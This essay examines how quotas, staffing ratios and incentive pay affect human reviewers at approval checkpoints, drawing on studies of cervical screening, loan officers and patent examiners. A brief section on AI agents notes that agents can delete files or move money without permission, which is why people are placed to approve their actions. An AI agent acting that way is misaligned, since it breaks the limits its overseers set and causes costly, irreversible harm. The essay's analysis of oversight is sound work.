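# Reviewer quotas, staffing ratios and the authority to refuse under production pressure

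## Approval checkpoints and the pressure to keep work moving

An approval checkpoint is a step where a person must approve or reject something before it takes effect. A pharmacist checks a prescription before the patient takes it home, a bank underwriter decides whether to approve a loan, and a patent examiner decides whether to grant a patent. The person who approves or rejects is the reviewer, whatever their job title.

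Organizations set up checkpoints because some mistakes are much easier to prevent than to undo. The check therefore has to come before the action. The 2026 paper *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that an AI system that asks permission after doing something irreversible is only notifying the person. Likewise, a bank that wires the money for a loan before sending the file to its underwriter is only notifying the underwriter.

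Reviewers can approve something they should have rejected (a false approval) or reject something they should have approved (a false rejection). A reviewer can avoid all false rejections by approving everything, or all false approvals by rejecting everything, so counting only one kind of error is a poor way to judge the quality of the review. Either error can do serious harm. A pharmacist can cause an overdose by wrongly approving a prescription, or leave a patient without insulin for a weekend by wrongly rejecting one.

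Production pressure is any demand for output or speed that has bad consequences for reviewers who reject or pause work. It mostly encourages false approvals, and it can reduce a checkpoint to a formality where reviewers sign without really deciding anything.

### Why rejecting costs the reviewer more

A rejection causes trouble immediately. The applicant phones, the salesperson complains, the file goes back into the queue, and the manager sees the delay in that day's figures. A wrong approval causes trouble later, if at all. A borrower may default after three years, or a court may strike out a bad patent after ten, and by then the reviewer may have changed jobs. A bad patent may also never be challenged.

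Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that rejecting an item costs the reviewer an amount *c* in hassle, for certain. A false approval costs her *B*, but only if somebody traces it back to her, which happens with probability *q*. If she thinks the item is bad with probability *p*, then her own interests favor rejecting only when

*p* × *q* × *B* > *c*

Suppose the blame for a false approval is 100 times worse than the hassle of rejecting an item, *c*. If the reviewer were blamed for every false approval, she would reject anything with more than a 1% chance of being bad. If she is blamed for only one in twenty, the threshold rises to 20%, and she approves items she thinks have a one-in-six chance of being bad. These numbers are invented, and most reviewers care about more than their own position. But the inequality leaves out the harm to the patient or the lender, and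 production pressure works by raising *c*.

### Four routes of pressure

The pressure reaches reviewers through too little time, scoring by volume, dependence on the people who want the approval, and fear of reprisal.

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times that people who oversee an algorithm like the one behind Gmail's spam protection have many cases to review on a tight schedule. They will often go along with the algorithm, according to the school's report of his comments, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites earlier studies in which time pressure and complex tasks seemed to increase people's over-reliance on a computer's advice. Part of the problem is staffing, since there have to be enough reviewers for the number of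 items and the minutes each one takes.

Scoring by volume affects even reviewers who could take longer. A quota is a number of items or decisions that a reviewer must complete in a set time, with consequences for missing it. An insurance clerk's monthly score, for example, might count closed files. Approving a car repair closes the file, while writing to the garage about an odd bill keeps it open for another two weeks and adds nothing to the score. If a computer proposes denying the claim, the quickest option is to accept the denial, so the pressure favors whatever the system has proposed, whether or not that helps the applicant.

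Reviewers who depend on others for work can feel pressure to approve even when nobody scores their performance. A home inspector who gets most of her work through estate agents knows that the agents earn their commission only if the sale closes. A single remembered incident can also make a reviewer fear reprisal. A site engineer about to refuse to sign off scaffolding, with forty workers standing around, remembers what happened to the last engineer who refused.

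Lack of time stops a reviewer from finding a problem, while scores, dependence and fear affect whether a reviewer who has found one reports it. More colleagues would help the person checking Gmail bans but do very little for the home inspector.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs time to examine the item, the competence to judge it, authority to refuse it, and protection when using that authority. Authority to refuse means the power to reject or stop an item, which can then go ahead only if a defined procedure reverses the refusal. A reviewer lacks this authority if a manager can quietly pass the item to a more obliging colleague.

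Sarah Sterz and colleagues arrived at a similar list by way of philosophical accounts of moral responsibility. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) they propose that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can change the outcome;
- epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation and about what would help;
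- self-control: she can choose an action and carry it through, which takes attention and a clear head;
- fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

Authority to refuse corresponds to causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the person's interventions by default. Competence and time both support epistemic access, and time also helps with self-control.

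Protection for reviewers who refuse is harder to place in the scheme proposed by Sterz and colleagues. They distinguish pseudo-options from options that are real but unattractive, and a refusal that would get the reviewer fired seems to be one of the unattractive ones. Her fear then counts under fitting intentions, because they list conflicting interests there as a reason oversight fails. This places the fault in the reviewer's motives, although her employer may well have created them. The scheme is conceptual, and Sterz and colleagues describe the evidence on human oversight in general as mixed. Lawyers have a related standard, meaningful human involvement, which distinguishes a human decision from an automated one that a person only passes on.

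### People in front of AI agents

Some of the newest checkpoints are for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or making payments, rather than only producing text. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, explain why organizations want a person to check these actions. Agents can take wrong actions with costly or irreversible effects, such as deleting files or moving money without permission. Developers build agents to work out their own steps, and nobody can list all the possible sequences. Developers therefore cannot test for every failure beforehand, so somebody has to judge the actions while the agent is running.

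The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), advises organizations to require approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletions, and unusual behavior such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. It also suggests that organizations can ask for a written justification before a reviewer approves or rejects a high-risk action, which would reduce the advantage of approving quickly.

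Organizations have a strong incentive to hurry approvals, because they adopt agents to save labor and every approval request uses up some of the labor saved. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undermine the main attraction of agents, their autonomy, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) warns that when review becomes a bottleneck, organizations are tempted to reduce it.

### The moral crumple zone

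A checkpoint also records who approved a decision, and that person can be blamed if it goes wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how a human operator can take the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

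Elish's first case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, in which over a third of a reactor's uranium core melted. Operators misread the situation and shut off the backup pumps that would have cooled the core. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer the level from another tank, which misled them. Managers had put up with a clogging pipe for weeks rather than shut the reactor down. They had also directed workers to test valves and document the tests in a way that cut corners and saved time and money. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish agrees that the operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, but she objects that much of the coverage ignored the other causes.

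Another of her examples is closer to an approval checkpoint. In 2015 Tesla proposed that a self-driving car would change lanes only after the driver approved the maneuver by clicking the turn signal. The driver would keep all of the responsibility even though the software did the driving.

Elish also describes a case in which the press blamed the computer instead of its operators. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give patients massive overdoses. The technicians could not have known of the malfunction except from patients who felt pain, and by the time the public heard of the accidents, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that operators are most exposed to blame right after a sudden, well-publicized accident. A handful of famous accidents cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that a person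 who signs off on work can bear full responsibility without the time, information or authority to match. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies her term to AI agents and cautions against adding people to a chain of delegated tasks merely to absorb liability.

### Green's objection, and evidence that reviewers catch errors

Green goes further and criticizes the rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies legitimize faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the person who checks the output and leave the algorithm unchanged. This creates a false sense of security and lets vendors and agencies shift blame to frontline staff. Green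 argued in a co-written op-ed, which the Berkman Klein Center excerpted in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021), that requiring "meaningful" involvement does not solve the problem. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adoption.

The study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, published the year before Green's article, is the best reply among these works. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a computed risk score from 1 to 20. They could follow the score without approval, but needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without an investigation if the score for the child's predicted risk of removal from home was 18 or higher. A technical fault then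 caused the tool to display wrong scores in some cases, so the researchers could compare the scores workers saw with the correct ones.

The workers caught many of the errors. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Among the investigated cases in that range, more than half of those with underestimated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. Workers also resisted the label that called for a supervisor, investigating 66% of all the cases that carried it but 57% of those that carried it by mistake.

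That last figure supports both sides. Workers noticed that something was wrong, but they still investigated most of the wrongly labeled cases. Some of those cases may have deserved it on other grounds. Workers were also better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues credit the workers' access to the original records, the time to inspect them, and their training in making these decisions before the score existed, but could not test which of these mattered most. The study counts against the stronger claim that people cannot do the job. It does not refute Green's point about legitimacy, since an agency could cite these same workers as a reason to leave a bad tool alone.

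### Why organizations count output

Managers have good reasons to measure speed. People waiting for a medicine, a benefit payment or a business loan can be harmed while a reviewer rechecks their case, and a long delay can be as bad for them as a refusal. Counts of finished work also help managers see where the queue is growing and which office needs more staff. These counts are available every week, whereas it may take years to learn whether a loan decision was correct.

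Extra scrutiny also uses up capacity. In Allegheny County, the share of reports that workers sent for investigation stayed at around 45% after the score was introduced, probably because the agency was already investigating as many cases as it could handle. The share of investigations that ended without services or a link to an existing case fell from 63% before the score to 56% after. Some of those investigations were surely worth doing, but each one took up an investigator's time and put a family through an inquiry. A high number of rejections also doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful, since people override accurate computer recommendations too, as Sterz and colleagues point out.

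## How many reviewers a workload needs

An organization can estimate how many reviewers a checkpoint needs before opening it. The estimate uses four numbers: the items that arrive each day, the minutes a proper review takes, the minutes each person has for reviewing each day, and the share of those minutes the organization plans to fill (the target utilization).

reviewers needed = (items per day × minutes per item) ÷ (review minutes per person per day × target utilization)

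Suppose an AI agent sends a company's finance team 1,200 payment requests a day, and checking one properly takes 4 minutes. Meetings, breaks and messages leave each reviewer 6 hours a day for reviewing. The requests take 80 hours to check each day, so the minimum is 14 reviewers (80 ÷ 6 = 13.3). At a target utilization of 80%, the company needs 17.

If the company has only five reviewers, the same formula gives the time they can afford:

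minutes per item = (reviewers × review minutes per person per day × utilization) ÷ items per day

Even if the five reviewers use every minute available for review, they have only 1.5 minutes per request. If they insist on taking 4 minutes per request, they clear 450 requests and leave 750 at the end of the first day, and by the end of the week 3,750 are waiting. The manager set the 90-second limit by hiring five people, perhaps without ever deciding that a payment deserves 90 seconds. Minimum nurse staffing ratios fix part of this calculation by law, whereas a rule that only requires a manageable caseload leaves the calculation to someone else.

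### Why reviewers need slack

Planning to fill only 80% of a reviewer's day leaves time for uneven arrivals. If a reviewer has nothing to do at ten o'clock and six requests arrive together at eleven, the idle time at ten can't be used to review them.

The simplest queue model has one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and review times that vary randomly around an average of *t* minutes. (Both the gaps between requests and the review times follow an exponential distribution.) If the reviewer is busy for a share *u* of the time, the average wait before a review begins is

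*t* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

For 4-minute reviews, the wait is 4 minutes at 50% utilization, 16 minutes at 80%, 36 at 90%, 76 at 95%, and more than six and a half hours at 99%. The wait climbs steeply because the formula divides by the spare time, 1 − *u*, so near full utilization, halving the spare time roughly doubles the wait.

A team that shares one queue does much better, because its members are seldom all busy at once. In the same model, the 1,200 payment requests would wait about 5 minutes each on average with 14 reviewers, and about 17 seconds with 17. A five-minute wait may be acceptable, but if one of the 14 reviewers is ill, the other 13 can clear only 1,170 requests a day, and the backlog grows by 30 every day she is away. A team of 17 could have three people absent and still keep up.

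When there are more requests than the five reviewers can handle, they can let the backlog grow, check only some of the requests, or spend less time on each. Suppliers complain about a backlog. If only some requests are checked, somebody has to choose which ones, and this can be a sensible policy if the company picks the large or unusual payments. Shorter reviews need no decision from anybody, and every payment still carries an approval, so review time is probably the easiest thing to cut without anyone outside the team noticing.

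### How long a review should take

The minutes per item should come from timing competent reviewers while they work carefully, with no target, on an ordinary mix of real cases. The timing has to include opening the file, looking things up and recording the decision. It should also cover whole working days, since people cannot keep up the pace of a good hour all day.

Cervical screening is a good example of what goes wrong otherwise. Screeners, called cytotechnologists, use a microscope to look for abnormal cells on slides from Pap smears, which test for early signs of cervical cancer. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a computer system that picks out 22 small areas of each slide for the screener to examine, with a limit of 200 slides in a day of at least eight hours. Elsheikh (2012), in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*,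 calculated that an eight-hour day at this limit allows 144 seconds per slide. Handling and aligning the slide takes 48 seconds and the computer records take 43, which leaves 53 seconds for the 22 areas, or 2.4 seconds each.

The manufacturer's trial left out the computer work. Its fastest screener's average of 230 slides a day was extrapolated to eight hours from only about 4.2 hours of screening a day. The American Society of Cytopathology task force chaired by Elsheikh recommended at most 7 hours of screening in a shift, with two paid 15-minute breaks and a half-hour lunch away from the microscope. It also recommended that a laboratory's average workload not exceed 70 slides a day, counting a slide as half if the screener examines only the areas the computer has picked.

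Even a well-measured average doesn't show how long the hard cases take. Suppose 90% of the payment requests take 2 minutes and 10% take 22 minutes, because the supplier is new or the bank details have changed. The average is still 4 minutes. A manager who holds reviewers to 4 minutes on every request gives the easy ones twice the time they need and the hard ones less than a fifth. Reviewers need to be free to use the time they save on easy requests for the hard ones.

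Hard cases also lengthen the queue, since one long review holds up everything behind it. With this mix, requests to a single reviewer at 80% utilization wait 26 minutes on average instead of 16. If the share of hard requests doubles to 20%, the average review rises to 6 minutes and the company needs 25 reviewers instead of 17. A manager who staffs by request count would miss this change, because the agent still sends 1,200 requests a day.

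### What faster review does to accuracy

Sokolovskaya, Shinde, Ruchman and colleagues (2015) tested the effect of speed in a pilot study, discussed in the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*. They measured how long five radiologists usually took to report CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis. Each radiologist then reported 12 scans at normal speed and 12 of similar complexity at double speed. The five made 6 major misses in 60 cases (10%) at normal speed and 16 in 60 (about 27%) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. The difference was statistically significant (*P* = .032), but the study included only five radiologists and 120 reports. Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a case mix closer to the usual workload.

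Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. A study of brain, head, neck and spine imaging, described in AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors*, found that radiologists read an average of 46.6 exams on shifts with a diagnostic error and 34.1 on shifts without one. Part of that gap would appear even if speed did no harm, because more exams mean more chances for an error. The study also found that shifts with perceptual errors, where the radiologist failed to see something, averaged 49.5 exams, against 43.3 for shifts with errors of interpretation. This difference is more informative because more exams create more chances for both kinds of error, and it suggests that a heavy load especially impairs the search of an image.

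By contrast, AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which CT reports with discrepancies took an average of 25.8 minutes and control reports 25.0. The difference is not meaningful, but the CT sample was only 27 exams and the times varied widely. Difficult scans probably also take longer and produce more errors, which could mask the effect of haste. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* covers a review by Muroff and Berlin, who object that many papers on the question generalize from a few radiologists reading a limited number of scans.

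It helps to distinguish reviewers who are naturally fast from those who are hurrying. Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, followed three cervical screeners through 9,667 smears in eight weeks. The screeners worked at their usual pace for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for three weeks, then towards a target about 15% higher for two. Their average rose from 87.8 slides a day to 118.5, and the time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. The share of slides they marked as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. The fastest screener marked the highest share as abnormal at her usual pace, but her share also fell the most when she sped up.

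The screeners saw different patients in each phase, so some of the drop could be chance. The share of abnormal cases they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, which was not quite statistically significant, and the fall in the most serious findings could easily have been chance. However, the borderline cases they did flag in the last phase were more often positive for high-risk human papillomavirus, which causes most cervical cancer. This fits what the screeners said afterwards, that they had begun to ignore subtler changes. Colleagues rescreened every slide, which protected the patients.

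Together, the two experiments that changed people's speed are fair evidence that pushing a reviewer well beyond her normal pace makes her less accurate. They involved eight people in total, so they don't establish a safe speed for other kinds of review.

### The legal cap on cervical screening

In late 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that laboratories were misreading Pap smears, and it attributed missed cancers to excessive workloads, poor quality control and poorly educated staff. Congress held hearings the next spring and passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicare, Medicaid, and Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Program* (2009).

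California laboratories already could not ask a screener to read more than 75 slides a day, but the screener could volunteer to read more. Many laboratories therefore paid by the slide, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Pap Smears* in 1988. Screeners could also take a second job. The president of the state's association of cytotechnologists estimated that about 150 people in the Los Angeles area did so, averaging 150 to 250 slides a day.

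The federal rule, 42 CFR 493.1274, closes both gaps. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting all the laboratories where they work. They must take at least 8 hours to examine 100 slides, an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. A shorter day lowers the maximum in proportion, so someone who screens for four hours may examine 50.

The 100-slide limit is a maximum, and a supervisor must set a limit for each screener based on that screener's record of accuracy and reassess it at least every six months. A qualified colleague must also review at least 10% of the cervical cases that screeners judged negative. The laboratory picks these cases at random, includes some from patients at higher risk of cancer, and completes the review before it reports the results.

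Some states are stricter. New York caps cervical slides at 80 a day, or up to 96 for an accurate screener with the laboratory director's written approval. Proposed revisions in the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) appear to raise the general cap to 100 and remove the exception.

The federal government's 1992 rules allowed far more time for testing screeners' competence, giving them 2 hours for 10 slides, or 12 minutes each. Two consumer groups sued, because Congress had asked for testing under normal working conditions as far as practicable. A court agreed in 1995, and the government proposed cutting the test to 45 minutes. Almost all of the roughly 760 comments opposed the cut. Commenters pointed out that test sets contain more abnormal slides than ordinary work does, and that the workload limit was a maximum, not a target. An appeals court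 reversed the ruling on this point in 1996, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services withdrew the proposal in 2000. The commenters had a point about the abnormal slides, but passing at 12 minutes a slide does not show that a screener can do the job in less than 5.

### Whether the cap worked, and how it becomes a target

Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on cytology, considers workload limits a key reason screening has improved since 1988 (Paxton, 2010, *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers*). She said some screeners had quotas of more than 200 slides a day before then. She also said that whoever chose the numbers had no scientific backing for them. But the cap was introduced with competence tests, rescreening and reviews of patients' old slides, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from theirs.

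The possible benefit is large. In the simulation study *Effect of the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA '88)*, cutting the share of missed abnormal smears from 15% to 5% prevented 66 invasive cancers per 100,000 average-risk women screened. That figure assumes that no woman loses access to the test. Slower screening costs more, and critics of the law argued that it would reduce access for the women at highest risk.

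The 10% review probably catches few mistakes. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, a second look at negative slides finds only about 30% of the missed abnormalities if the mildest are counted, and none if only more serious ones are. At the 30% rate, a laboratory that rechecks a random tenth of its negatives would catch about 3% of its misses. The misses that rescreening fails to find also inflate the laboratory's estimate of its own accuracy. Most laboratories that measure themselves by rescreening report detecting well over 95% of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%.

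The federal rule forbids laboratories to use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target, and the FDA repeated the warning for computer-assisted screening in 2010. Yet Robert Bredt, a laboratory inspector whom Paxton interviewed, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had their personal limit set at the maximum. Supervisors have a reason to choose the maximum, because a lower limit reduces output and they have to justify it, while the government has already approved 100. The president of a California screening company foresaw this in 1988, when legislators were considering a cap of 80. She asked the Los Angeles Times why anyone would hire a slower screener when they could get one who reliably did 80.

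Laboratories also find it easier to check the daily total than the hours behind it. Bredt said that when he found a screener over her limit, the laboratory had never noticed. Staff checked that nobody had read more than 100 slides in a day, but the forms did not show whether someone had read 60 slides in four hours, ten more than the limit for that time.

A number can become a target even when the people in charge say it isn't one. Elsheikh and colleagues told their three screeners that the higher figures were expectations, not a quota. The screeners set themselves a quota anyway, and two worked to a timer. They stopped showing each other difficult slides because it took too long. In interviews four days after the study ended, they said they had thought less about the patients and had hated the guilt.

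## What volume targets do to loan approvals and patent grants

The cervical screeners who stopped showing each other difficult slides did what the multitask model in economics predicts. In this model, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom described in 1991, an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, and strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the others.

A reviewer's two tasks are volume (deciding more items) and care (examining each one properly). Suppose her employer pays her

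pay = salary + *a* × items counted + *b* × care measured

She can't spend the same hour on both tasks, so she has a reason to spend it on the one that pays more. If nobody can measure care, *b* is zero, and with any volume bonus she loses money when she spends an hour on care. On a plain salary *a* is zero too, and neither task pays better. Holmström and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus, so a salaried reviewer still works but gains nothing by hurrying. An employer who needs care and can't measure it may therefore do better with a small volume bonus, or none, even if the staff get through less. The employer can also split the job so that the person with the volume bonus isn't the one who has to be careful.

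A hypothetical loan officer earns $20 for every loan she approves. In an eight-hour day she can skim 16 files and approve them all, for $320, or read eight files properly and reject a bad one, for $140. Reading properly costs her $180 a day, of which $160 comes from handling eight fewer files and only $20 from the rejection. Even an officer who is willing to reject loans therefore has a reason not to read the files properly.

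Under the model, hurried reviewers could approve too much or reject too much, depending on which decision counts towards the target and which is quicker to make. Banks usually pay commission only on loans they make, and a patent examiner has to write out reasons for a rejection but not for a grant, so the pressure favors approval in both jobs.

Heider and Inderst (2012) applied the multitask problem to loan officers who both find borrowers and report what they learn about them. In their model, stronger competition between banks makes finding borrowers more important. A bank may then approve loans on the figures alone, ignoring its officers' impressions of applicants, and pay the officers by volume.

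### Loan officers on commission

In January 2005, one of the largest US commercial banks tried paying some of its small-business loan officers in New England by volume. Until then, all of them had earned a fixed salary. About half moved to 80% of their old salary plus a bonus based on the dollar amount they lent (50% of the score), the number of loans (25%) and how quickly they decided (25%). The bank hoped they would find new borrowers. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, compared the two groups before and after the change, using data on more than 30,000 applications and 130 officers.

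The bank had two personnel computer systems left over from a merger and introduced the bonus for officers on one of them, so the officers did not choose their group. In 2004 the two groups had received similar applications and made similar loans. This comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment, but much better than comparing banks that chose different pay schemes.

The officers on the bonus brought in no more applications than before, and no better ones. They approved more of what they already had. The number of loans rose by 31% and the average loan by 15%. In 17% of their approvals the amount was larger than the applicant had asked for, compared with about 3.5% in the comparison group. Decisions, which had taken around 40 days, came about three days sooner. The share of loans that went into default within a year rose by 1.2 percentage points, or 28% above the comparison group's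 rate of 4.3%. (The paper's abstract puts the increase at 24%.)

On paper, the loans looked as good as before, with similar credit scores, interest rates and internal risk ratings. Agarwal and Ben-David conclude that the officers had ignored unfavorable soft information, the things an officer learns from interviewing an applicant that are hard to express as a number. This is an inference, since researchers can't observe soft information directly, but the approvals support it. Officers on the bonus gave outside credit scores nearly twice as much weight as other officers did, and gave little or no weight to their own risk ratings.

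The bank had two safeguards. Officers could take part in the bonus scheme only if a later review found no more than 5% of their approvals unsatisfactory. A committee also made each decision, and it included a branch manager whose pay did not depend on the officers' bonuses. Defaults rose anyway, perhaps because both checks relied on a file that the officer had put together. Agarwal and Ben-David fitted a statistical model to the 2004 loans. It predicted the salaried officers' defaults in 2005 but failed for the officers on the bonus, mainly on their unusually large loans. The bank's risk managers, who tracked actual defaults every month, noticed the rise. At the beginning of 2006 they recommended ending the scheme, and the bank put everyone back on a salary.

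Targets with a deadline can also loosen approvals as the deadline approaches. Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers’ decisions*, used daily records from a US bank that gave its mortgage officers a minimum monthly quota. Output rose greatly towards the end of each month, when the bank assessed the quota. The officers processed applications faster and approved some marginal ones, and borrowers whose mortgages dated from the last working day were more likely to fall behind on their payments. An earlier version of Agarwal and Ben-David’s *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* also reported that poor loans were more common among those made at the end of the month. Part of this pattern may also come from difficult files piling up until the deadline.

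In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011) used an experiment to isolate the approval decision, because loan officers in a working bank can also influence who applies and on what terms. They recruited 206 loan officers from Indian banks, with a median of ten years' experience, and had them review real small-business loan applications from the past. Each session had six files: four loans that had performed, one that had gone bad, and one application that the lender had turned down. The officers made more than 14,000 decisions under randomly assigned pay schemes.

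The baseline scheme paid officers 20 rupees for approving a loan that performed, nothing for approving one that defaulted, and 10 rupees for a rejection. Officers approved 71% of the files under this scheme. A volume scheme, which paid for every approval, raised that share by about 8 percentage points, let through many more of the bad loans, and reduced profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size.

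The volume scheme also changed how officers judged applicants, leading them to give better risk scores even though the scores did not affect the officers' pay. Scores improved by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the paper's main results and 0.3 in its introduction. A supervisor who checked approvals against those scores would have thought the loans safer than they were.

The multitask model predicts that these officers would read less. Cole and colleagues found no significant drop in the number of sections they opened, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out. Some of the damage probably came from officers applying a lower standard to files they had read just as fully. Approving everything would have earned the officers the most, but they stopped well short of that, which Cole and colleagues attribute to concern for their careers and reputations.

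### Whether penalties and delayed pay repair the damage

There is a serious case for volume pay. When a bank turns away sound borrowers, it loses their interest payments and they don't get their loans. A plain salary gives staff no financial reason to clear the queue. In the Indian experiment, lending was profitable on average under every scheme, including the volume one. The New England bank was responding to competitors that already paid for performance, and its customers got faster answers. A lender that makes enough profit on good loans can sensibly accept more defaults. The problem in New England was that the bank got more defaults than it had expected, on loans that looked no riskier.

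One fix is to penalize reviewers for bad approvals, which gives the *b* in the formula a value. Cole and colleagues tested a scheme that rewarded good approvals and penalized defaults. Officers became 11 percentage points less likely to approve bad loans, while their overall approval rate fell by less than 4 points. Profit per loan rose by $149 to $176, about 3% of the median loan. In sessions where officers had to pay to see more of the file, they bought about one extra section per application.

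A real bank can't impose that penalty on the day of the decision, because it has to wait to see whether the borrower repays. So Cole and colleagues delayed the payments in some sessions by 90 days, and the extra effort disappeared. Officers on the penalty scheme had bought 1.2 more sections than officers on the baseline when payment was immediate, but they bought about 0.5 fewer when it was delayed. Delay apparently weakens harmful incentives as well as useful ones, since officers on volume pay approved just as many loans when payment was delayed, but somewhat more profitable ones.

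In another version, officers received 200 rupees (about $4.50) at the start of the session and could lose it through bad decisions. This imitates a clawback, where an employer takes back a bonus it has already paid. The officers read slightly more and approved slightly fewer loans, but neither difference was statistically significant. The test was weak because the officers could lose only a few dollars, whereas someone in a real job can also be fired.

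Penalties for poor loans don't remove the deadline effect either. *Financial Incentives and Loan Officer Behavior* (2019) examined a large international bank whose pay scheme rewarded volume and penalized poor loans. It found that officers at risk of losing their bonuses did more to find new borrowers and monitor existing ones, and that they changed their behavior more as the end of the month approached.

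The loans in the Indian experiment were also unusually well suited to penalties, because more than 90% of defaults came within the first five months, early enough to penalize the officer who approved the loan.

### Patent examiners with shrinking hours

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) work to a quota based on the hours the office allows for each application. The average is 19 hours, spread over a process that may last several years. In those hours an examiner has to read the application, search for earlier inventions, write up any rejection and answer the applicant's arguments. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, and an examiner must grant it unless they can set out reasons for rejecting it, so running out of time favors the applicant.

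Each promotion cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10% to 15%. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to measure how review time affects grants. Their data covered about 9,000 examiners and 1.4 million applications, filed from March 2001 onward and decided by July 2012. For each grade of the federal pay scale, the table shows the hours allotted for a complex technology and a simple one, and how much more often examiners granted patents than they had at GS-7.

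| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (percentage points) | Same, after separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, can sign first decisions | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
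| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Senior examiners have less time than junior ones, but they also differ in other ways, and Frakes and Wasserman had to separate the effects. They compared each examiner with her own earlier record, so an examiner who had always been lenient would not distort the result. Supervisors assign applications more or less at random within a technical group, so senior examiners weren't just getting better inventions.

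The effect of experience was harder to separate from that of promotion, but examiners reach each grade after different numbers of years. From GS-12 upwards, where many examiners stay at a grade for several years, their grant rates jumped at each promotion and eventually fell while they remained at the new grade. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that examiners gradually get better at finding grounds for rejection, until the next promotion reduces their hours. Pay rises within a grade, which leave the hours unchanged, did not produce the same jumps.

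Looser supervision remains a possible explanation for the higher grant rates, because examiners gain the power to sign their own decisions in the last two promotions. Grant rates also rose at the earlier promotions, which don't change the formal rules on supervision, but supervisors may still check a promoted examiner less closely. Frakes and Wasserman point out that rejections for obviousness fell the most, and these take the longest because the examiner has to piece together several earlier documents. But an examiner who was merely slacking might also drop the slowest work first, which weakens this argument. Their better argument is that supervisors would have to relax at each promotion and then slowly tighten up again to explain both the jumps in grant rates and the later declines.

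A higher grant rate could mean that examiners had stopped rejecting good inventions. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices use similar standards and spend more on each application. Patents granted by GS-14 examiners were 7 percentage points (about 16%) less likely to succeed at both offices than those granted by GS-7 examiners. This suggests that the extra patents were weaker than average, though foreign decisions are an imperfect guide to whether a US patent is valid. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the USPTO would grant 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per application as a GS-7 examiner.

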